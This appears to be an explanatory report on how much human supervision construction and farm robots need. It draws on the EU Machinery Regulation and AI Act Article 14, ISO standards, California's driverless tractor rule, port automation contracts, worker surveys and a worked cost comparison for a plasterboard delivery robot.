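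The supervisor's commands are strictly limited. If a crew were about to carry a bath into the corridor, the supervisor could use this function to hold the robot back but not to send it another way. Read literally, the fourth condition would also disable the stop command whenever the camera failed, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the robot stop automatically when the supervisor loses the picture.

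Other conditions apply when a person drives the machine. A machine with a ride-on driver may travel only while the driver is at the controls. If the driver walks with the machine, it may move only while the driver keeps operating the control, and only at a speed the driver can match on foot. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. A plasterboard robot that could switch between handset control and autonomous driving would have to meet the conditions for both.

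### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has a separate rule on human oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
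- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act bases the amount of human oversight on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it, so it doesn't prescribe a level of automation. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no similar requirement for a robot's decisions.

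A robot with an AI safety component, such as a vision system that detects people, would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlapping requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including those on human oversight. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products and uses.

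| What starts to apply? | Original date | Date in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including the supervisory function | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as some software that allocates work to employees | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
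| Matching AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Manufacturers may therefore have to provide a supervisory function up to 18 months before they have to meet the AI-specific oversight requirements. They benefit because they should no longer need two separate assessments for one machine. EUROGIP pointed out in August 2026 that whether workers keep the same protection depends on the Commission's wording.

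The new requirements won't cover all the AI in a robot. Under the Omnibus, software that only makes a robot more efficient has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Software that chooses the plasterboard robot's quickest route might fall outside the requirements if a separate system reliably prevented collisions, even though the route is one of the decisions workers may most want to influence.

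### Robots behind guards and trucks without drivers

ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes more detailed technical requirements. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers often follow them to show that a machine is safe.

The ISO 10218 standard, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, such as welding arms, and the areas they work in. It doesn't require anyone to watch a robot that is running automatically. Designers must instead keep people out with guards, stop the robot when sensors detect someone, or limit its speed and force where people share its space. Someone who goes inside the guards to teach the robot a movement normally controls it directly, holding an enabling switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench their hand. The robot may then move at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

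ISO 17757:2019 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. In autonomous mode, a truck performs all its safety-critical functions without an operator, although a person may give it a destination. The standard relies on controlled access to the area where the machines work, the machines' own sensing and navigation, and a way to stop them remotely, an approach that suits mines much better than building sites.

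Both standards set conditions for running a machine without an operator, so they deal more with keeping people clear of the machine than with requiring a person in charge.

### An operator on the tractor

California is much stricter about where the person must be. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may ride elsewhere on the vehicle if the necessary controls are within reach, but may leave it only if a furrow guides the vehicle, it travels at no more than 2 miles per hour (about 3 kilometres per hour), and the controls are no more than 10 feet (3 metres) away. The operator must also have a good view of the vehicle's path and of any employees nearby.

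The rule therefore depends on where the operator is, not on the level of automation. A tractor that steers itself by satellite can comply while its operator sits idle. Read literally, the rule forbids a tractor that someone steers continuously from an office, even though that tractor is at level 1 of the ten levels.

The wording dates from the 1970s. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, it was meant to prevent rollovers and jumping off moving vehicles, both of which killed or injured field workers. A driverless tractor removes these dangers because nobody is on board. But it also removes the person most likely to notice a field worker in its path, so the main safety concern is now bystanders rather than drivers.

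In December 2021 Monarch Tractor, which makes self-driving tractors, asked California to let them run without an operator on board. The *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* describes the safeguards Monarch offered. The technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on the tractor. It would then run for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with a remote operator on site who received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. A single close call would prevent it from advancing to the next stage. Monarch also proposed warning signs, emergency stop buttons on both sides and the rear of the tractor, and a full stop before anyone came within 7 feet (about 2 metres).

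Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, recommended that the board reject the petition, arguing that there was too little data to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff were more sympathetic and recommended setting up an advisory committee. In June 2022 the board rejected the petition by four votes to three (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). An equipment manufacturers' association had already failed with a similar petition.

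The agency's concern was reasonable. If close calls happen at random, a tractor that averages one every 500 hours has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of getting through the second stage without any. But the rule keeps most driverless tractors out of the fields where their safety is in question, which makes data harder to collect. Cal/OSHA had recently given Monarch a temporary exemption for an experiment, and the board wanted to see the results before it considered changing the rule.

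California has since relaxed its position slightly. Agri-Pulse reported that a Cal/OSHA memo allows driverless farm vehicles if no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice limits them to empty fields. The board also set up an advisory committee, which found almost no injury data from anywhere, partly because accident reports don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Its staff then laid out four options:

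- Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields where people are working.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly.
- Make no new rule for now.

Farm groups and technology companies objected to the first three. The California Farm Bureau called the ban absurd because similar machines already run without a rider in parks and along roadsides. The state's winegrape growers argued that separate approvals would overwhelm the agency, and asked for an interim period of farm use while California collected data. An investor warned that waiting a year for a permit could put start-ups out of business, since they often raise money to last 18 months. Supporters of the machines also argued that autonomy can keep workers away from rollovers and pesticides,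 and one vegetable grower said his staff loved the equipment because it made their jobs easier.

A representative of the Operating Engineers union, whose members include heavy machinery drivers, wanted more information on accidents and near misses first. Safety experts called for recorders on the machines, clear boundaries, warnings to workers, and a final test of any model that would operate near people. These measures would protect field workers more directly than having an operator on board, and they are compatible with driverless tractors. The growers have the stronger case in empty fields, where there are no bystanders to protect, but the lack of data still supports the union's caution in fields with pickers.

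The board's chair said the board would not decide soon. In May 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the tractor committee, with no date for its next meeting.

### Semi-automated cranes at the docks

On the US East and Gulf coasts, the dispute over automation was mostly about jobs. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), have a contract that covers about 35 ports and runs until 30 September 2030, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. Nearly 99% of voting ILA members approved it in February 2025, after a three-day strike in autumn 2024 (Fortune, *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract*, 2025).

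Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that the longshore contract prohibits "fully automated" technology, meaning equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". The union and the employers must agree on any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they can't. The union can therefore delay a semi-automated crane but has no final veto.

S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous longshore contract already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) keeps the terms of that contract in force. The main change in the new contract was stronger job protection. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* lists job guarantees tied to the introduction of semi-automated equipment.

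These guarantees matter because the ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" is very narrow. The union complained in late 2024 that some semi-automated stacking cranes did about 95% of their work alone, with an operator taking over only for the last six feet of a container's move. The ban doesn't cover these cranes because they still involve a human. The union feared that employers would eventually automate the last six feet too. It had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, but it eventually accepted semi-automation in return for guaranteed jobs.

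During the negotiations, the employers said they weren't trying to eliminate jobs. They argued that modern equipment would make the work safer and let ports handle more cargo on limited land, which could also support more jobs. SupplyChainBrain's *ILA and USMX Officially Seal Six-Year Port Contract* reports that when both sides signed the contract in March 2025, they described it as good for everyone because it protected jobs and set a framework for new technology. The employers also agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, warned members that absenteeism would undermine the union's effort to outperform automation, so even the union felt pressure to show that people could compete with machines.

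West Coast employers have far more freedom. The *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), from the Pacific Maritime Association, an employers' group, quotes a contract that bars the union from interfering with employers' right to introduce "labor-saving devices", and says an arbitrator has upheld these provisions. At one terminal in Long Beach, autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators, according to Labor Notes. Dockworkers do similar work on both coasts, so the difference between the contracts probably reflects bargaining more than safety.

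### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its car plant in the US state of Georgia. The robots would start sorting parts in 2028 and move to assembly by 2030. Later that month, Hyundai's union in South Korea warned that no robot would enter the workplace without its agreement.

The union argued that humanoids would cost far less to run than workers' wages and would threaten employment. It was already worried that Hyundai was moving production from Korea to Georgia. Hyundai said the robots would relieve people of dangerous, repetitive and physically demanding work, leaving them to train and oversee the machines. Both could be right, since a robot that relieves workers of physically demanding tasks can also replace them.

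The union was asking for a say in whether the robots were introduced, not for someone to supervise them afterwards. Assigning a supervisor to each group of robots would have done little to meet its objection unless this kept enough people employed.

### Where each rule draws the line

The ten levels of automation describe how people and machines divide decisions, but several of the rules concern a person's position, a fence or an agreement. This makes the rules hard to compare, so the levels below are approximate.

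| Rule or position | Main purpose | Highest level of automation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, for autonomous mobile machines | Safety | About level 7, since the machine must keep the supervisor informed |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Safety and fundamental rights | No fixed level, but not level 10, since people must be able to override the system |
| ISO 10218 | Safety | No fixed limit during automatic running, if guards or other measures protect people |
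| ISO 17757 | Safety | No fixed level in a controlled area, but people must be able to stop the machine |
| California's farm equipment rule | Safety | No fixed level, but an operator must be on the vehicle or, in a few cases, within 10 feet of its controls |
| East and Gulf Coast port contract | Jobs | Anything short of full automation, with job guarantees for semi-automated equipment |
| Hyundai union's position | Jobs | Whatever the union agrees to |

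None of these laws or agreements has accountability as its main purpose. The Machinery Regulation defines a supervisor as a person "responsible for the supervision" of a machine, but the definition doesn't determine who would be to blame for an accident.

Most of these rules also help bystanders less than they might expect, because the person in charge can be out of sight. Only California's rule normally gives nearby workers someone they can see and signal to.

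## How should the preference affect the choice of automation level?

Because workers prefer supervised robots, a contractor considering a fully autonomous one has reason to look for hazards, consult the people who would work around it, and expect that crews may leave it unused. But the preference shouldn't rule out full autonomy, because workers can misjudge a robot and may change their minds after using one, and a rule against autonomy could keep other people in dangerous jobs.

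### Fear as a warning

People who use a corridor every day may know about hazards that a robot's manufacturer doesn't. If an electrician objects to a plasterboard robot only near the lift, it may be because crews there step backwards out of doorways carrying long pipes. Asking only whether people feel comfortable wouldn't reveal this, so contractors should ask where people want a supervisor and what they think could go wrong without one.

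Workers' fear of a robot may be mistaken, but their lack of concern is also poor evidence that it is safe. All but one of the construction workers Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that drones and mobile robots posed no significant threat to their safety, and the exception had witnessed a fatal accident with an industrial robot. Four workers were more worried that the robots would get damaged, and one person said, "Robots are smart enough to avoid collision."

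Checking a fear that turns out to be mistaken also costs little. Suppose an inspection costs £100 and only one complaint in 20 reveals a real hazard. Each hazard then costs £2,000 to find, which is probably much less than a broken leg would cost. A mistaken fear can also contribute to an injury, because a startled electrician could fall off a stepladder even if the robot would have stopped in time. In that case, the best remedy might be to make the robot turn earlier or approach more slowly rather than to add a supervisor.

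### Reluctance and use

The preference also matters because a crew that distrusts the plasterboard robot may go back to carrying boards by hand, in which case the robot saves no work.

General attitudes are a poor guide to how much people will use a robot, though. Construction Briefing's *Construction robotics sentiment improves as usage dips* reports on a 2025 survey in which 95% of contractors rated their company's robotics efforts as "good" or better, up from 74% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of companies using robots fell. These contractors were rating their companies rather than a particular machine, and cost may explain the fall. A trial in which the crew can refuse the robot would predict use better. If managers make the robot compulsory, as site managers interviewed in southern China said was typical, the preference may hardly affect use.

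Reluctance may also fade with experience, as it did slightly among the Finnish workers. A contractor who chose a robot for five years based on the first week's reactions might therefore give up a lot of benefit. It makes sense to measure use again after a few months and after any serious fault.

### A say for the people exposed

Someone who bears a risk for another person's benefit has a claim to a say in it, even if the risk is small. An electrician who gains little from a robot's deliveries, for example, could still end up with a broken leg. This is a moral argument, so no survey can prove or refute it. It supports consulting the electrician and explaining the decision, but it supports a veto less strongly, because other people's safety may depend on the same choice.

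Some workers want robots to have more autonomy. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, six of eight workers in structural trades, such as steelwork, preferred highly autonomous robots, mainly because the robots could take over hazardous work. One steelworker said that if the robot was doing its job right, "I do not want to supervise it at all." Six of eight workers in finishing trades, such as drywall and painting, preferred low autonomy because their work needs judgment and they wanted to keep control of it. A site-wide rule based on the finishing trades' preference would go against what most of the structural workers wanted, even though they have the most dangerous jobs.

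*A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment* (2026) describes ten US projects on which a company's robot installed parts of buildings' outer shells. The company estimates that the robot spared workers about 13,500 hours of work near edges they could have fallen from.

That is a good argument for using a robot, but not necessarily an unsupervised one. If someone can supervise the robot while standing well back from the edge, workers avoid the danger just as they would with an autonomous robot. Refusing autonomy keeps people in dangerous work only if the supervisor has to stand in the danger zone, or if paying a supervisor makes the robot so expensive that the contractor returns to manual work.

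### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed choosing a level separately for each of their four stages. As Niehaus and colleagues describe the method, designers pick a level for one stage and check whether it would overload people, make them lose track of the situation, lead them to rely on the machine too much, or let their skills fade. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, and adjust the level if necessary. Highly automated decisions are acceptable if nobody has to step in when the system fails, or if the person who does has time to respond.

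For the plasterboard robot, the result might look like this:

| Stage | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | Sensors can scan the corridor continuously |
| Analysing it | High, with the results on the supervisor's screen | The supervisor can see what the robot has failed to recognise |
| Deciding | 5 for routes and delivery times, but fully automatic for emergency stops | There is time to approve a route but not to prevent a sudden collision |
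| Acting | 8, within a speed limit and marked lanes | The supervisor has already approved the trip |

Workers' preferences matter most when choosing how much of the decision-making to automate, because the limited evidence suggests that they object more to a machine deciding than to a machine acting. Approving a route takes a few seconds, so requiring a worker's approval adds little delay.

Before comparing costs, the contractor should exclude any design that breaks the law or fails a safety limit. For example, the robot might have to stop for somebody who steps out three metres ahead. At 1.6 metres per second, even an attentive person steering from the site office couldn't stop it within that distance. The contractor would then have to rule out steering from the office at that speed without a collision sensor, however much the crew liked having a person in control.

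*A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment* treats safety the same way. When something goes wrong with the robot, the company may not respond by sending a worker back to the edge, however cheap that would be. Without this rule, a large enough saving could justify any risk. The paper acknowledges that the rule gives no credit for partly reducing a danger. Two designs can both pass even if one is twice as safe, so the contractor should still compare the remaining risks.

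### An invented comparison

Suppose three designs pass the safety limit. The contractor can compare them with a simple formula:

value = share of time used × benefit when used − cost

The share of time used is the proportion of the robot's available hours in which crews use it. The benefit is what the robot would be worth if they used it for all of those hours. The cost includes the wages of any operator or supervisor and doesn't depend on use. The figures below are invented, and the benefit and cost are in thousands of pounds a year.

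| Design | Share of time used | Benefit when used | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | 0.95 | 100 | 70 | 25 |
| Supervised | 0.90 | 180 | 60 | 102 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.50 | 240 | 20 | 100 |

Teleoperation is the most accepted design, but it is the least valuable because an operator has to steer all day. Full autonomy would be worth 196 if crews used it as much as the supervised robot. At 50% use, it is worth slightly less than the supervised robot. It is worth more once its use exceeds about 51% ((102 + 20) / 240), and at 80% use it is worth 172.

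A gap of 2 is too small to settle the choice, because an error of one percentage point in the share of use changes the value of full autonomy by 2.4. The contractor would learn more from a short trial than from refining the other figures.

The assumed 50% is also pessimistic. In the Tampere team's online comparison, people were 0.20 standard deviations less comfortable with fully autonomous robots than with semi-autonomous ones. Suppose people use a robot whenever their comfort exceeds a threshold, and 90% would use the supervised one. If comfort follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations would leave about 86% using the autonomous one, and its value would be about 186. Converting comfort into use is speculative, but it suggests that the average preference is too weak to make supervision the better choice in this example. Use would probably fall to 50% only if the crew had a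 stronger reason to avoid the robot, such as it having already dropped a load.

Even strong reluctance would matter less if it faded. If crews used the autonomous robot half the time for three months and 80% of the time after that, it would be worth 154 in its first year (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 172). If a bad accident cut its use to 20% of the time, it would be worth 28 a year.

### What the sum leaves out

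The formula adds up gains and losses without showing who receives them. Moving the plasterboard robot from supervision to full autonomy might affect people as follows:

| Who? | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Lower wage costs | Nobody on site who can easily explain an accident |
| Supervisor | No more monitoring | Hours, or the whole job |
| Labourers who used to carry the boards | Little, since the robot already carries them | The chance to move into the supervisor's job |
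| Electrician | Little | Nobody to signal to |

The contractor gets most of the benefit, and the electrician bears most of any extra risk of injury. A higher total doesn't make this division fair. The contractor could share the gain, for instance by guaranteeing the labourers' hours, or spend some of it on reducing the electrician's risk.

Firms' reasons for automating also make them likely to overlook some losses. Among the adopters of autonomous machinery that BuiltWorlds surveyed, 70% cited productivity, 70% precision and 50% safety. The managers Kim and colleagues interviewed gave the most weight to costs and benefits, and 13 of the 19 preferred high autonomy. The workers said costs and benefits shouldn't be the main reason to automate.

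The calculation counts forced use the same as willing use. A contractor could raise the share of time used from 50% to 90% by ordering crews to accept the robot, and the calculated value would rise from 100 to 196 even if the crews were as uneasy as before. The share should therefore come from a trial in which workers can refuse to use the robot.

The contractor's accounts also won't show changes in the quality of workers' jobs. One finishing worker told Kim and colleagues that if a robot delivered her bricks autonomously, she would end up working at its speed, which she called demotivating. In the German survey that Niehaus and colleagues analysed, employees who received more instructions from software or machines reported more repetitive work and less influence over their pace. These links were weak, and may arise because repetitive jobs are easier to automate. Still, a plasterer who has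 to keep up with a robot loses some control over the pace of work.

### Published frameworks

In *Investigating Stakeholder Perception and Developing a Decision Framework for Robot Adoption*, Vora, Aryal, Willoughby and Wang used the views of people across the construction industry to write a step-by-step guide for firms deciding whether to robotize a task. Respondents' main reasons for using a robot were that it could save time by reducing rework and help with monitoring and quality control. The main barriers were high costs and a shortage of skilled workers.

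In the same project, Aryal, Wang and colleagues (2022) also asked how much control people would give a robot, covering 11 types. *Development of Robotics & Automation Roadmap for Road Construction/Maintenance Projects* reports that most respondents supported sharing control between human and robot in various scenarios, which fits the general preference for some human control. But a contractor can't infer from an industry-wide majority what one crew thinks about one corridor, so a framework built on such views works better as a starting point than as a final answer.

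A framework can use physical evidence about workers as well as their opinions. *Enhancing Decision-Making for Human-Centered Construction Robotics* (Schmailzl, Saffert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for choosing between full, partial and no robotization, and tries it on a real bricklaying process. The method uses recordings of workers' movements and computer models of the human body. Such a method could show that a task strains workers' backs even if they have stopped complaining about it, but it can't detect a fear of being hit.

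A planning guide from Penn State University gives project teams a way to consider such fears. In Penn State's *Evaluate Solutions*, the team drafts a plan for the robot, collects people's concerns and then refines the plan. In *Make Decision*, the team considers which risks the robot would reduce, increase or create. Listing these separately is useful because, in a single total, the benefit to the labourers' backs could obscure the new risk to the electrician.

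### Changing the level during the day

Adjustable autonomy lets a robot work alone when conditions are good and brings in a person when they aren't. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that this could help. In a laboratory, a two-armed robot drilled holes in a concrete plate under three arrangements. In the first, ten beginners steered it with a virtual reality headset and handheld controllers. In the second, the person chose the target and moved the arm close to it, the robot lined up the drill and made the hole, and the person then withdrew the arm. In the third, the robot followed a fixed program alone. Each figure below comes from 100 attempts.

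| Conditions | Holes completed with shared control | Holes completed by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| A quarter of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Half of the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| Three-quarters of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |
| Other objects moving nearby | 74% | 42% |

Steering throughout was worse for both the beginners and their work. They completed only 53% of holes, even in normal conditions, and found steering much harder than sharing control, with an average workload of 61.7 out of 100 compared with 32.9.

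Suppose something blocks three-quarters of the robot's view for one hole in five. These results suggest that the robot alone would complete about 83% of the holes and shared control about 80%. Switching to whichever was better for each hole would raise that to about 91%.

That estimate assumes perfect switching between arrangements, which Chen and colleagues didn't test because each attempt used only one. The program also couldn't adapt to changes, so a more capable autonomous robot might need less help. Completing a hole also doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

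Whenever the level changes, the person and the robot may each rely on the other. If the plasterboard robot changes level 12 times an hour, its supervisor has to keep track of 96 changes in an eight-hour day. A supervisor who misunderstands one change in 200 would make a mistake about every two days, compared with about once in 100 days if the level changed only twice a day. Frequent changes also interrupt the supervisor, who may be dealing with another robot.

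Separate thresholds for lowering and raising the automation level would prevent many needless changes. For example, the robot could request supervision when something blocks half of its view, but resume working alone only after at least 80% has been clear for ten minutes. With a single threshold, people walking past could make it switch back and forth. The robot should also stop before handing over control and wait for the supervisor to confirm the change.

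The operator and the robot need to follow the same rules about whose command takes priority. In the drilling system, an emergency stop overrides everything. Limits on force and movement come next, then the operator's commands, then the robot's own program. While the robot is drilling by itself, the operator can stop it but can't take over the steering. People nearby also need to know when the automation level changes. An electrician who is used to signalling to a supervisor could be in danger after the robot has switched to working alone, so the robot should clearly show its current level.

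### Stepping up over months

A contractor can also raise the level gradually as evidence accumulates. Several people interviewed for *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) wanted robots to gain autonomy as trust in them grew, particularly for tasks with delicate objects. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with simple jobs such as monitoring progress and delivering materials, then moving on to finishing work in controlled spaces. For the plasterboard robot, the steps could be:

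1. An operator walks behind the robot and steers it, while the crew points out awkward corners.
2. The robot drives itself along routes that a supervisor approves.
3. The robot chooses its own routes within marked lanes, and a supervisor on site responds to alerts.
4. The robot delivers without a supervisor, but only at times when the corridors are empty.

Where the law requires a supervisor, the contractor would have to stop at step 3.

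Workers' trust alone shouldn't justify a higher level of automation, because people can trust an unsafe robot. The best evidence is a record in which the supervisor notes whether each intervention prevented harm or only a delay. If the supervisor never had to prevent harm in 300 trips, and the trips are independent, the true rate of such interventions is probably below one in 100 trips (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trips). That may be enough for the supervisor to stop approving each route, provided the collision sensor works.

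It is not nearly enough to rule out rare injuries. To show that the robot would cause harm on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the contractor would need about 30,000 trips without a problem, or 750 working days at 40 trips a day. The company with the ten US projects had no safety incidents in 4,528 robot-hours, but that record is still consistent with a rate of about one incident every 1,500 hours. Contractors would need to pool their records, and to test the sensors and brakes directly instead of waiting for accidents.

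Evidence from one site may not apply to the next. *A Decision Framework for Early-Stage Construction Robotics Deployment* warns that a company's first three sites don't represent the next thirty. On the first nine projects, the robot arrived on open flatbed trucks. The tenth was due to use an enclosed truck, where lifting the robot out would have taken about half the headroom. The crew noticed beforehand and lost only two hours. A plasterboard robot that has reached step 3 on one building should perhaps start at step 2 on another, especially if the corridors are narrower.

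Who decides matters because managers tend to want more autonomy and face less of the danger. One reasonable arrangement is for a safety specialist to confirm that the robot meets the limit, and for representatives of both the supervisors and the bystanders to agree to each increase in autonomy. Representatives who refuse should say what evidence would change their minds, because otherwise a refusal could last indefinitely, even if other workers would benefit from the increase.

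Lowering a robot's level of autonomy should be much easier than raising it. Any worker should be able to stop the robot, and a near miss should return it to the previous level until somebody has found the cause. A software update, a new floor layout or an unfamiliar crew could also justify a lower level, because the robot's past record may no longer apply. Another reason could be that the supervisor has been given more robots than one person can handle. However, returning to manual steering only helps if somebody still practises it.

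### Workers' part in the design

There is little direct evidence that involving workers in design makes robots safer or increases their use. One project that could provide some, described in SEISMEC's *Before introducing AI at work, find out what workers really think* (2026), is still at an early stage. O'Neill and Brown of University College Cork plan to ask workers the same questions before or just as a new technology arrives and again near the end of the project. Workers help write the questions, which cover trust, fairness, job quality and participation. The researchers also plan interviews and workplace observations.

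This would show how attitudes change, which a single poll can't. It would be harder to tell whether participation caused the change, because the workers would also get training and become familiar with the technology. Comparing the results with those from similar workplaces that provide the same training but don't involve workers in the design would help.

Experiments on giving people more control have had mixed results. People were more willing to use a forecasting model they could adjust, but the Austrian factory employees made more mistakes when they divided the work themselves. Participation may therefore increase acceptance without improving performance, and a contractor should check both.

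Workers can contribute most before the contractor has settled the details. The crew lining the walls could choose the drop-off points, and the electrician could mark on a floor plan where the robot should slow down. The contractor would still have to test these choices, since a convenient drop-off point might block a fire exit. If the route, speed and timetable are already final when workers are consulted, consulting them can't change much, and they will have less reason to speak up about the next robot.
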